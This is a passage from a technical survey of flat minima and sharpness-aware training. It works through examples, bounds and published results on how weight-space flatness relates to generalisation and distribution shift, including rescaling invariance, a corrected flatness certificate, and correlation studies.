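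Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a small network of about 90,000 weights. They trained the network on the training set, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of training and test data that were 1 to 100 per cent test data. The distance between the two solutions grew roughly in proportion to the share of test data. The theory predicts this, because mixing in a share η of test data multiplies r by η. Along the line between the two minima, the training loss, when shifted by Δ, looked much like the test loss.

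This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. MNIST's training and test images are very similar, so the shift was mild. Proportional growth also provides little information about the inverse Hessian, because a fixed number of short training steps would move the weights in proportion to η whether or not they reached a new minimum. When fine-tuning starts, the slope on the training data is about zero, so the slope on the mixture is η times the slope on the test data.

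### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss is 5(w − z)², which has curvature 10 everywhere. This loss has no upper limit, so the example illustrates only the geometry. In the training distribution, z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the test distribution the mean is 0.3. The best weight for each distribution is its mean, so the two best weights differ by Δ = 0.3.

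The formula gives the same answer, 0.3, since the leftover slope is −3 and the curvature is 10. The KL divergence is 0.045, so the strong-convexity limit is √(0.09 × 100)/10, which is also 0.3. On the test distribution, the loss at the training minimum is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 above the lowest attainable loss.

A user who knows only the training loss would try to predict this excess from the worst-case rise within a radius ρ, which is 5ρ²:

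| Radius ρ | Predicted excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.45 |

A radius of 0.1 is a third of the correct length, and because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the predicted increase in loss is a ninth of the correct value.

With several weights, the radius that a shift requires also depends on the direction of Δ. If the steepest curvature is 10 but the curvature along Δ is only 0.1, a displacement of 0.3 raises the loss by 0.0045. A radius of 0.03 is then enough, because a step of that length in the steepest direction raises the loss by the same amount. So when the two surfaces have the same shape, a radius of ‖Δ‖ is safe but may be much larger than necessary.

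### Finite samples also move the minimum

A displacement arises even when the test data come from the training distribution. In the example, the minimum of the training loss is the mean of the n training values, which typically lies about 1/√n from the true mean. The average excess loss is 5/n. With 100 examples, the typical displacement is 0.1 and the average excess loss is 0.05. With 50,000, they are about 0.0045 and 0.0001. Both grow with the number of weights. For 1,000 such weights and 50,000 examples, the total displacement has a length of about 0.14 and the excess loss is 0.1.

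The displacement from the minimum of the training loss to the minimum on the test distribution is therefore the sum of a sampling part, which shrinks as n grows, and a shift part, which does not. If the test mean is 0.3, the average excess loss for the single weight is 0.45 + 5/n.

*ZENITH* (2026) uses the sampling part to explain why flat minima should have better test accuracy. If λ₁ is the largest curvature, the displacement Δ raises the loss by at most λ₁‖Δ‖²/2, so a smaller λ₁ lowers this upper bound.

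This explanation treats Δ as fixed while the curvature changes, but the formula for Δ in *GA-SAM* divides by the curvature. Suppose the leftover slope stays at 3 while the curvature falls from 10 to 1. Δ then grows from 0.3 to 3 and the excess loss from 0.45 to 4.5, so the flatter solution does worse. If the leftover slope instead falls in proportion to the curvature, Δ stays at 0.3 and the excess loss falls to 0.045.

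Zhang, Luo and colleagues estimate how curvature and the displacement ‖Δ‖ are related in a network. Under a common assumption about the Hessian, curvature is proportional to G² and ‖Δ‖ to √k/G, where G is the average gradient strength per weight and k is the number of weights. They use this to give larger perturbations to layers with weaker gradients. But when we multiply curvature by squared displacement, G cancels and only k remains, so by their rough estimate flatness would have no effect on the excess test loss. The shift argument can suggest how large a perturbation to use, but it doesn't establish that flat solutions perform better under a shift.

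### One weight change for all the images

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) translates changes to images into changes to weights more directly. If an image changes by a distance of at most γ, some change to the weights has the same effect on the network's output for that image. The length of this weight change is at most γ times the output's sensitivity to the image divided by its smallest sensitivity to the weights. The result relies on a Taylor expansion, so it is most reliable for small changes.

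Reproducing the effect of a distribution shift may take a different weight change for each image. Suppose a new camera changes the model's output on one photograph as if a weight had gone up, and on another as if the same weight had gone down. No single weight change reproduces both effects, so a worst case that applies one perturbation to the whole training set can miss this shift, even if the radius is large enough for each photograph. A worst case computed separately for each example, as in m-sharpness with m = 1, would include it.

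In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) ask the reverse question of which distributions a given radius covers. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In a simplified model where training changes a single layer, perturbing the weights has the same effect as multiplying the data density by the exponential of a quadratic function. A solution that is flat up to some radius has the same loss on every distribution that perturbations within that radius can produce.

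That set is quite narrow. Multiplying a density in this way cannot create a new kind of image, because a density of zero stays zero. If the original distribution is Gaussian, only its mean and covariance change.

Their clearest experimental result comes from rounding the weights of CIFAR-10 models from 32 bits to 8. They measured how far the generated images were from real ones using FID, a standard score for which lower is better. The ordinary model's FID rose from 34.5 to 48.0, while that of the model trained with SAM barely changed, from 9.0 to 8.9. A perturbation radius suits this problem well because the rounding error is itself a perturbation of the weights.

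### Why random noise can understate a shift

The examples so far use the worst case within a radius. Random noise of the same length usually has only a small component in the steep directions, so it can raise the loss much less. If a model has 1,000 weights, with curvature 10 in one direction and none in the others, a distribution shift that moves the minimum by 0.3 in the steep direction raises the test loss by 0.45, but Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.3 raises the training loss by only 0.00045. The two increases would be equal if the curvature were the same in all directions.

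Real shifts may well favour directions that random noise mostly misses. If changing the weights in some direction leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, that direction contributes nothing to the leftover slope E_D[r∇ℓ]. The displacement therefore comes from directions that change the loss on at least some examples, while random noise spreads evenly over all directions.

### Changes that no radius covers

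The constant c in the formula for L_T is the rise in the lowest attainable loss, which cannot be inferred from the displacement Δ. In the single-weight example, suppose the test mean stays at 0 but the variance rises from 1 to 1.2. The best weight is still 0, so Δ is zero, but the lowest attainable loss rises from 5 to 6. A classifier's lowest attainable loss similarly rises when a new camera produces blurred photographs, some of which no longer show enough detail to identify the object.

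A change in the labelling rule can be worse. If the labels of two classes are swapped in the test data, a network that was always right will misclassify every example from those classes, even if its training error is zero throughout a very large ball around its weights.

The perturbed training loss uses only the training examples and their original labels, so a change in the test distribution doesn't affect it at any radius. A user could enlarge the ball until it contained weights that misclassify every training example, but the resulting upper limit of 1 on the error rate would be true and vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1.

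### Bounds that include the shift

The alternative is to give the shift its own term. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, do this for domain generalisation, where a model trains on some kinds of image and must work on another kind it has never seen. With one training domain, their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any weights w,

L_T(w) < ( maximum of L_S(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ γ ) + ½ · Div(D, T) + √( ( v ln(n/v) + ln(N/δ) ) / n )

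The terms are:

- The worst-case training loss within a radius γ, as in SAM.
- Half the divergence between the two distributions. This half is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to any event, and it lies between 0 and 1. With several training domains, the theorem uses the average.
- A covering term, which allows for the finite sample. N is the number of cells of width γ needed to cover the weight space, (diameter/γ)^k rounded up. The VC dimension v is the largest number of examples that the models in a cell can label in every possible way, and the theorem uses the cell with the largest covering term.

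The proof has two separate parts. For any model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, L_T(w) exceeds L_D(w) by at most ½ · Div(D, T), provided that both distributions follow the same labelling rule. Essentially the same counting argument that removed the noise condition from SAM's theorem then limits L_D(w) by the worst-case training loss plus the covering term. (Since that argument needs only one point per cell, v seems unnecessary.)

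The radius γ appears only in the second part. Enlarging it raises the worst-case loss and reduces the number of cells, but does not change the divergence, which compares two distributions and does not depend on the weights. Suppose the paper's network, which has about 23 million weights, is trained on 10,000 examples and its weight space has a diameter of 100. Even without v, the covering term is about 132 at γ = 0.05 and 110 at γ = 0.5.

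Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the covering term goes to infinity as γ approaches zero, when it should approach the value for ordinary training. They attribute this to the looseness of the union bound.

The first part of the proof makes no use of flatness and works with any bound on L_D. The earlier PAC-Bayes example bounded the noisy network's risk by 0.17. If the probabilities that D and T assign to any event differ by at most 0.1, the same network's risk on T is at most 0.27. In SWAD's theorem, the worst-case loss helps bound the error from having a finite sample, and the divergence term accounts for the whole shift from D to T.

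The divergence term can be very large. PACS, one of the benchmarks Cha and colleagues use, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. If a model is trained on the first three and tested on sketches, the event "the picture is a sketch" has a probability of about 0 in training and 1 in testing. Half the divergence is then about 1, so the bound is vacuous whatever the perturbation radius. If the pictures stay the same and only the labels change, the divergence is zero, but the assumption of a common labelling rule fails. Cha and colleagues note that a further term could account for different rules.

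Yoo and Yoon adapt the theorem to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. A wider range of alterations acts like a larger γ and reduces the covering term, but the divergence between the original training distribution and the test distribution stays in the bound.

### Sharpness-based bounds from 2024

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, use a less demanding measure of the shift. They divide the space of examples into K cells and compare the share of training and test examples in each. If a new camera changes every photograph slightly, but each stays in its cell, this distance is zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

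L_T(w) ≤ L_S(w) + d + 2e + 3√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n )

where d is the sum of the differences in the cells' shares, and e is the most that the loss can differ between a training example and another example in the same cell. Larger cells reduce d but usually increase e.

Sharpness affects the bound through e. For a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, Zou and colleagues show that e is at most a multiple of the sharpness plus another term. They define sharpness as the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the curvatures. A flat solution can therefore tolerate small changes within a cell. The term d covers movement between cells, and no perturbation radius can replace it.

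The number of weights does not appear in the last term, which is an advantage for large networks, but the bound can still be vacuous. One of the paper's synthetic experiments has 500 training examples and 1,000 cells, for which the formula gives a last term of about 5. The paper shows that the bound is tighter than an older one, but that does not make it informative.

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare one set of weights on one distribution with another set on a second distribution. Their bound contains the sharpness within a radius ρ, the distance between the two sets of weights, and the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It is 0.3 in the single-weight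 example. If the same weights are used on both distributions, the distance between the weights is zero but the Wasserstein distance remains. The bound also keeps SAM's large penalty and SAM's assumption that noise does not lower the risk.

They extend the result to gradual domain adaptation, in which a model adapts to a series of intermediate distributions by labelling each new set of examples itself and retraining on those labels. They report that the extended bound is asymptotically no better than an earlier bound that ignores sharpness, and is looser for finite samples.

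### Does sharpness predict performance under a shift?

None of these bounds gives a useful number for a realistic network, but sharpness could still help in choosing between networks. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues tested this in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which extends Jiang and colleagues' comparison to shifted test data. They trained many versions of three convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They then tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies common corruptions, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of small perturbations. The task and the classes stayed the same.

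Each measure was used to predict, without using the altered images, which network in each of 26 sets had the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on those images. The score, called normalised regret, is 0 for picking the best network in the set and 1 for picking the worst.

| Basis for the choice | Mean regret | 95% interval | Picks in the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness under random noise × distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
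| Sensitivity of the loss to the input image | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Rise in loss after one SAM step | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Validation accuracy on unaltered images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Validation loss on unaltered images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

Sharpness was clearly better than a random choice. Its advantage over ordinary validation accuracy is less certain, because the intervals overlap and do not account for some sets sharing an architecture or even the same networks. Sensitivity to the input did as well as sharpness, and measuring it does not require perturbing any weights.

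Reliability also depended on which hyperparameter differed between the networks. For one architecture on CIFAR-10-C, many measures ranked pairs of networks that differed only in learning rate at about chance level or worse. They did much better on pairs that differed only in weight decay. A measure that works well on average could therefore mislead someone who is tuning the learning rate.

The main analysis included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a threshold that Nakai and colleagues did not set in advance. They warn that the network with the smallest gap may not have the highest accuracy on altered images, but this is probably a minor problem here. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of at most 0.01 means that each network classified at least 98.5 per cent of the training examples correctly. When every network has almost the same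 training accuracy, the gap mostly reflects accuracy on the altered images. The results may not carry over to natural shifts or to other types of network.

Zou and colleagues also found that flatter networks did better on unseen rotations of MNIST digits, although they had to rescale the sharpness values to compare different training methods. In their linear regression experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced both the sharpness and the test loss under distribution shift. But the penalty increases the curvature in every direction. The sharpness fell only because their measure multiplies curvature by the squared length of the weights, which the penalty shrinks, so this result is not evidence for flatness in the usual sense.

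### Does training for flatness help under a shift?

Cha and colleagues compared several training methods on PACS, holding out each of the four kinds of picture in turn. Their method, SWAD, averages the weights at every step in a stretch of training chosen using validation data.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training domains | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6% | 85.3% |
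| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| CutMix, which combines parts of different images | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

SAM's gain on the unseen domain was not statistically significant. Its accuracy across five benchmarks averaged 64.5 per cent, compared with 64.2 for ordinary training in the paper's own runs, and on one benchmark it was 4.5 percentage points worse. SWAD, which averages weights, reached 66.9 per cent and found flatter solutions than SAM. Averaging weights may also help in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness.

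Schapiro and Zhao report better results for SAM. Across four datasets, SAM improved accuracy under a shift by an average of 4.76 per cent in relative terms, or about 3.4 percentage points, compared with Adam, a standard training method. Most of the gain came from a version of MNIST with altered pixel values, where accuracy rose from 85.0 to 93.9 per cent. SAM's learning rate was also ten times that of the Adam baseline, which might account for part of the difference.

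Their test on rotated digits illustrates that a perturbation radius can do little about a large shift. A network trained on upright digits had to recognise digits turned by 60 degrees. Its accuracy was 25.3 per cent with Adam and 26.1 per cent with SAM. Gradual adaptation through 50 intermediate steps raised it to 93.8 per cent with Adam and 94.5 per cent with SAM. Nearly all of the improvement came from unlabelled images of partly rotated digits rather than from the perturbation.

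### When a mismatched radius makes a guarantee false

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies only to the training distribution, so it doesn't cover photographs from the new camera. If it limits the risk on the training distribution to 0.17 and the error on the new camera's photographs is 0.40, the bound is still true. A different perturbation radius would not extend the bound to the new camera.

The guarantee becomes false if someone extends it to the new camera on the grounds that the perturbed training loss allows for small shifts. In the worked example, a radius of 0.1 allows for an excess loss of 0.05, but the actual excess is 0.45. The extended guarantee would hold if it covered only shifts with a displacement of at most 0.1, unchanged curvature and no rise in the lowest attainable loss, but then it would not apply to a displacement of 0.3.

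A bound with an explicit divergence term is safer. In SWAD's theorem, any γ fixed in advance gives a valid bound as long as the labelling rule stays the same, and a poor choice of γ only makes the bound looser. The bound can fail if the user omits or underestimates the divergence.

A user cannot determine the length of Δ from the training data, because r depends on the test distribution. With labelled test examples, the user could fine-tune the network and measure how far the weights move, but the same examples can be used to bound the test error directly, just as held-out data are used when there is no shift. With 1,000 labelled photographs from the new camera and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3.9 percentage points above the observed error rate for a network chosen without using those photographs, whatever the displacement or the labelling rule.

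## Whether flat solutions predict well on new data

The informal version of the theory, that flat solutions have low risk, combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a bound with a flatness term holds, which requires a proof. The second is that a measure of flatness correlates with test error across trained networks, which requires measuring both. The third is that flatness causes good performance, in which case making a network flatter should improve it. The first claim does not imply the second, since most of the bounds in earlier sections hold but are far too loose to predict test error. Nor does the second imply the third, since a measure can correlate with test error because the learning rate affects both.

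### Rescaling a ReLU network

All three claims need a definition of flatness, and the usual definitions depend on how we scale the weights. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number a and dividing the next by a can change the measured flatness, but leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to argue that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation on their own.

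Suppose a network has one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second, and there is a single training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function.

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Sum of curvatures, u² + v² | 2 | 100.01 |
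| Largest rise in loss within ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The two versions make identical predictions on any data, but the second is about 50 times as sharp. A perturbation of radius 0.014 raises the second version's loss about as much as one of radius 0.1 raises the first's. A radius of 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the weights.

In larger networks, rescaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by a² and multiplies those within the second by a². Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent version whose largest curvature is as high as we like. Under definitions based on volume, such as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's large connected region of low error, every minimum instead counts as infinitely flat. In the example, the low-loss region follows the curve uv = 1 out to infinity and has infinite area.

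So a sharp solution can predict well. The argument is weaker for showing that a flat solution can predict badly, because rescaling cannot make every solution as flat as we like. In the example, u² + v² is at least 2 when uv = 1.

### Why the PAC-Bayes bound survives

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on both the KL divergence and the perturbed training loss, and rescaling changes both. Suppose training started at u = v = 0.5. The squared distance from that point is 0.5 for the first version and about 90 for the second, sharper version. The second version also needs a noise variance σ² about 50 times smaller to keep the same average rise in training loss, so its KL divergence is about 9,000 times as large. Its bound is much looser but still valid.

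The user can avoid even this loss. Dinh and colleagues note that applying the same change of parameters to the prior and the posterior changes flatness but not the KL divergence. If we rescale both distributions, the noise becomes ten times larger in the first layer and ten times smaller in the second, and every term of the bound stays the same. The prior cannot use a value of *a* that depends on the training data, but the theorem allows any posterior, so the user can instead undo the rescaling and evaluate the bound around u = v = 1.

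In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) conclude that sharpness alone cannot ensure generalisation and that PAC-Bayes bounds balance sharpness against the size of the weights. They also describe a second problem of scale. Once a classifier gets every training example right, larger scores still lower the cross-entropy, so training keeps enlarging the weights. Their size then mostly reflects when training stopped.

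Scaling up the last layer's weights can flatten the loss without changing any predicted class. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. For an example with a score difference of 2, multiplying the last layer's weights by five raises the difference to 10. The curvature falls from about 0.105 to 0.000045, so the loss becomes more than 2,000 times flatter in those weights. The same scaling also flattens the loss of a network that has memorised random labels.

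### Measures that allow for scale

The simplest remedy is to measure each change relative to the weight it alters. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in training loss over all changes ε with

(ε₁/w₁)² + (ε₂/w₂)² + … ≤ ρ²

Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. For example, at ρ = 0.1 it is 0.011 for both versions of the two-weight network. Dividing by the overall size of a layer does not guarantee this invariance, because one can also rescale a single hidden unit.

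The accompanying bound improves less than the measure does. It still relies on SAM's assumption that noise does not lower the risk, and its penalty still contains ‖w‖², which rescaling changes. In practice, the method also adds a small constant η to the size of each weight so that weights near zero can move. The permitted region then contains an ordinary ball of radius ηρ, so the result is essentially SAM's theorem for that smaller ball, with a higher worst-case loss.

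Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, explain in more detail why flatness might matter. If a layer multiplies features φ by weights w, changing the features to φ + Aφ is equivalent to changing the weights to w + wA. So if the loss is flat in the weights, it also tolerates small changes of this kind in the features. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts. One depends on how well small neighbourhoods around the training examples' features represent the data distribution, and the other on how much the loss changes within those neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods are representative and the correct label is constant within each, flatness largely determines the gap.

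Relative flatness combines a layer's curvature with the squared size of its weights, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it. The theory assumes that the labels have no noise and that the model is at a local minimum of the training loss. Where two classes mix closely in feature space, the label changes within a neighbourhood, and a flat solution can be wrong throughout part of it. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) adapts relative flatness to convolutional networks, where calculating it directly would take too much computation.

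Rényi sharpness, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the scale by dividing each curvature by the sum of all of them. If pᵢ is the share of direction i, the measure is

−(1/(1 − α)) · ln( Σ pᵢ^α )

with α as an adjustable order. A layer with curvatures 1 and 1 scores −0.69, the lowest possible value for two directions, and so does a layer with curvatures 100 and 100. At α = 0.5, curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1 score −0.36. The measure therefore captures how evenly the curvature is spread, and ignores how much there is. It is invariant when a whole layer changes scale, but not when a single unit within the layer does.

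Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, instead divide the curvature, given by the Hessian H, by the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. Their measure is the trace of G⁻¹H. Rescaling changes G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

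This works only with the exact matrix. The experiments use a diagonal estimate with a small damping constant, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not fully invariant. For the MNIST networks trained with SGD, the estimate was always about 500 times the ordinary sum of curvatures, so both measures ranked the networks in the same order. In a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the exact diagonal entries of G and H are equal, so without damping the diagonal version would only count the weights that affect the loss. The paper's PAC-Bayes bound, as printed, has the sharpness in the denominator, so it gives flatter solutions a higher limit, the opposite of what the text concludes.

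Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) show in *Flatness After All?* that a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature, gives the expected generalisation gap for large samples under two conditions. The network must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and its errors and confidence must be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. For uncalibrated networks, the estimates stay reliable unless the network is overly confident. This exception makes sense because scaling up a network's output scores can flatten the cross-entropy without changing its predictions.

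### A false certificate

Invariance does not make a measure safe to use in a guarantee. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a certificate that Nils Philipp Walter and colleagues derived from relative flatness. The certificate gives a radius within which no change to an example should raise its loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The radius applies to the input or its features, but the derivation converts changes in features into changes in the last layer's weights. For a change of length δ, the certificate limits the rise in loss to

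(δ²/2r²) · B + (δ³/24r³) · Km, with B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

W contains the last layer's weights, h is the feature vector, and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. K is the number of classes, m is the number of features, and r is a lower bound on the norm of h.

Walter and colleagues left the term proportional to δ out of this expression, arguing that the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. But training only brings the average slope to zero, and the slopes for individual examples can be nonzero and still cancel. For a small enough δ, any term proportional to δ exceeds both terms in the expression.

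Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, two in class 1 and one in class 0, all with the single feature x = 1. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, so the average slope is zero although no individual slope is. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a class 1 example by 0.00232. The certificate's expression allows an increase of only 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.0299, yet the move of 0.01, well inside that radius, raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

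This certificate is false, not merely loose. Opazo's repaired bound restores the missing term. For any change d to the features,

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

where g is the slope of that example's loss in feature space and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. It needs no assumption that training has reached a minimum. Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance ε gives the radius

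2ε / ( ‖g‖ + √( ‖g‖² + D²ε/2 ) )

In the three-example problem this is about 0.00043, some 70 times smaller than the false radius.

Opazo then tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images for each network and changing the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The first column gives the size of the change relative to the length of the feature vector.

| Relative change | Cases where the loss rose by more than the curvature term | Missing term ÷ curvature term (median) | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise (median) |
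|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements, but it becomes loose as the change grows. At a tolerance of 0.10, the radius computed from curvature alone allowed a rise above the tolerance for 24 per cent of the model–image pairs. These tests changed the features directly, so a radius for the image itself also needs a limit on how fast the features change with the image.

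B also has the defect that it can be made as large as we like without changing the model's probabilities, by adding the same vector to the weights of every class, which shifts all the scores equally. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles B on average, compared with subtracting the mean weight vector from each class's weights. The exact relative flatness does not have this problem, because B is only an upper limit on it. The repaired bound avoids it by using only differences between classes.

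### Flat solutions that fail

Flatness does not guarantee low risk, even with a better measure of flatness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* uses a strict definition, under which a flat solution has zero training loss throughout a ball of radius ρ around it. Such a solution can have a risk that does not fall as the training set grows, even when the losses are convex and smooth, a setting where gradient descent predicts well.

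A small version has 10 training examples and 1,024 weights, plus one extra weight that is always on. Each example switches each of the other weights on or off at random. The loss is zero if the vector of switched-on weights has length at most ρ, and otherwise it is half the square of the excess over ρ.

Any particular weight is off in all ten examples with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 63 per cent chance that this happens to at least one weight. Setting such a weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a flat solution, with zero training loss everywhere within distance ρ. But new examples switch this weight on half the time, so at ρ = 0.1 the risk is about 0.20. Setting the extra weight to ρ and the rest to 0 instead gives zero loss on every possible example, so the risk is zero. This solution is sharp, however, because it lies on the edge of the zero-loss region, and a step of length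 δ outwards raises the loss by δ²/2.

The construction refutes the guarantee that flat solutions predict well on new data. It doesn't show that flat solutions are generally worse, because setting all the weights to zero gives a flat solution with zero risk.

In the same paper's convex problems, SAM can also end at a bad solution because its uphill step has length r however small the gradient is. The construction uses tiny slopes to steer these steps, one direction after another, towards weights that no training example tests. After T steps with learning rate η, the excess risk can be of order η²r²T. The paper also proves that with as many steps as examples, n, the average risk is at most of order 1/n + r²n, while gradient descent achieves order 1/n. With 50,000 examples and a radius of 0.05, r²n is 125, so the upper limit is useless. It matches the guarantee for gradient descent only if r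 is around 1/n or smaller.

These are extreme worst cases. The number of weights must grow like 2^n, where n is the number of examples, and for 50,000 examples 2^n has more than 15,000 digits. In the results for SAM and its exact version, the radius also exceeds the true flatness radius of the loss, and the paper leaves open what happens at smaller radii.

### When the flattest solutions do predict well

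Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, obtain a positive result by restricting the data and the network. The network has one hidden layer, an activation such as ReLU, and enough hidden units to fit all the training examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a multi-index model, meaning they depend on only a few directions of the input. The number of training examples equals the input dimension.

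Vardhan and colleagues measure flatness by the sum of curvatures, after rescaling each hidden unit to make that sum as small as possible. This removes the ambiguity that Dinh and colleagues found. They then consider solutions that fit the training data but predict badly because their hidden units are almost perpendicular to the relevant directions. In a ReLU network, even the flattest rescaling of such a solution has a sum of curvatures about √n times the lower limit for any solution that fits the data, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, this factor is about 100, ignoring constants.

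The flattest solutions also have provably low risk when the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction. A solution counts as flattest if its sharpness is within a constant factor of the lower limit, which forces the network to spread its output weights evenly over the hidden units. The excess risk then falls at best as 1/√n.

This second result requires labels that a network of the same kind can reproduce almost exactly, with almost no label noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise's standard deviation must be below about 0.00007, compared with labels of size about 1. The results also hold with high probability for a single model, not for all the flattest models at once. Vardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters because the trained model depends on the data. They also have no algorithm that is guaranteed to find the flattest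 solutions.

The experiments used 500 examples, 100 input dimensions and 5,000 hidden units. When the labels depended on five directions, the flattest solution had low risk with every activation tested. When the labels depended on one direction and the network used ReLU, the link between flatness and low risk was poor. The link also failed for a target that depended on 50 directions and that such a network cannot approximate well.

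Vardhan and colleagues argue that the convex counterexample does not contradict their result, because it needs inputs made of zeros and ones and a specially designed loss. They say the same of a 2023 counterexample by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, in which some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks fail on the XOR problem, with inputs of −1 and +1. Both replies seem right. Whether flatness guarantees low risk depends on the data distribution and the network, so no general proof can rely on flatness alone.

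### What the correlation studies found

A measure that fails as a guarantee can still help predict which networks will do well on new data. In a large 2019 comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that flatness-based measures correlated better with the generalisation gap than weight norms, margins or measures of optimisation did. Later work made it less clear how well flatness predicts generalisation.

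Kwon and colleagues varied four training settings and compared ordinary and adaptive sharpness using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Networks compared | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Differing only in batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Differing only in learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
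| Differing only in weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Differing only in dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 |

A measure with a correlation of 0.174 ranks about 59 per cent of pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.636 ranks about 82 per cent correctly. Among the separate settings, the only large improvement is for weight decay, which directly changes the size of the weights. We would expect this if scale had been distorting ordinary sharpness. Neither measure was much use for comparing dropout rates.

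In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger datasets and modern architectures. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, they found little or no correlation with generalisation. Also in 2023, Simran Kaur and colleagues found that the largest curvature does not always predict generalisation, even for networks trained by standard methods. The earlier correlations were probably real but specific to the networks and settings that each study varied.

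Results from 2025 and 2026 are similarly mixed. The figures for Ahmed and colleagues' small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 show how a correlation can break down:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 95,000 | 60.9% |
| 32 | 0.01 | 128,000 | 77.3% |
| 128 | 0.05 | 149,000 | 74.8% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 386,000 | 80.3% |
| 512 | 0.01 | 803,000 | 76.6% |
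| 128 | 0.001 | 1,176,000 | 71.7% |

The flattest network was the least accurate, and the most accurate one had intermediate flatness. Ahmed and colleagues explain the first row by unstable training at a high learning rate. That is plausible, and it means one should compare flatness only between networks that fit the training data about equally well. On MNIST, the relationship between flatness and accuracy was much closer. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the measure from 388 to about 72,000 and lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 97.7 per cent.

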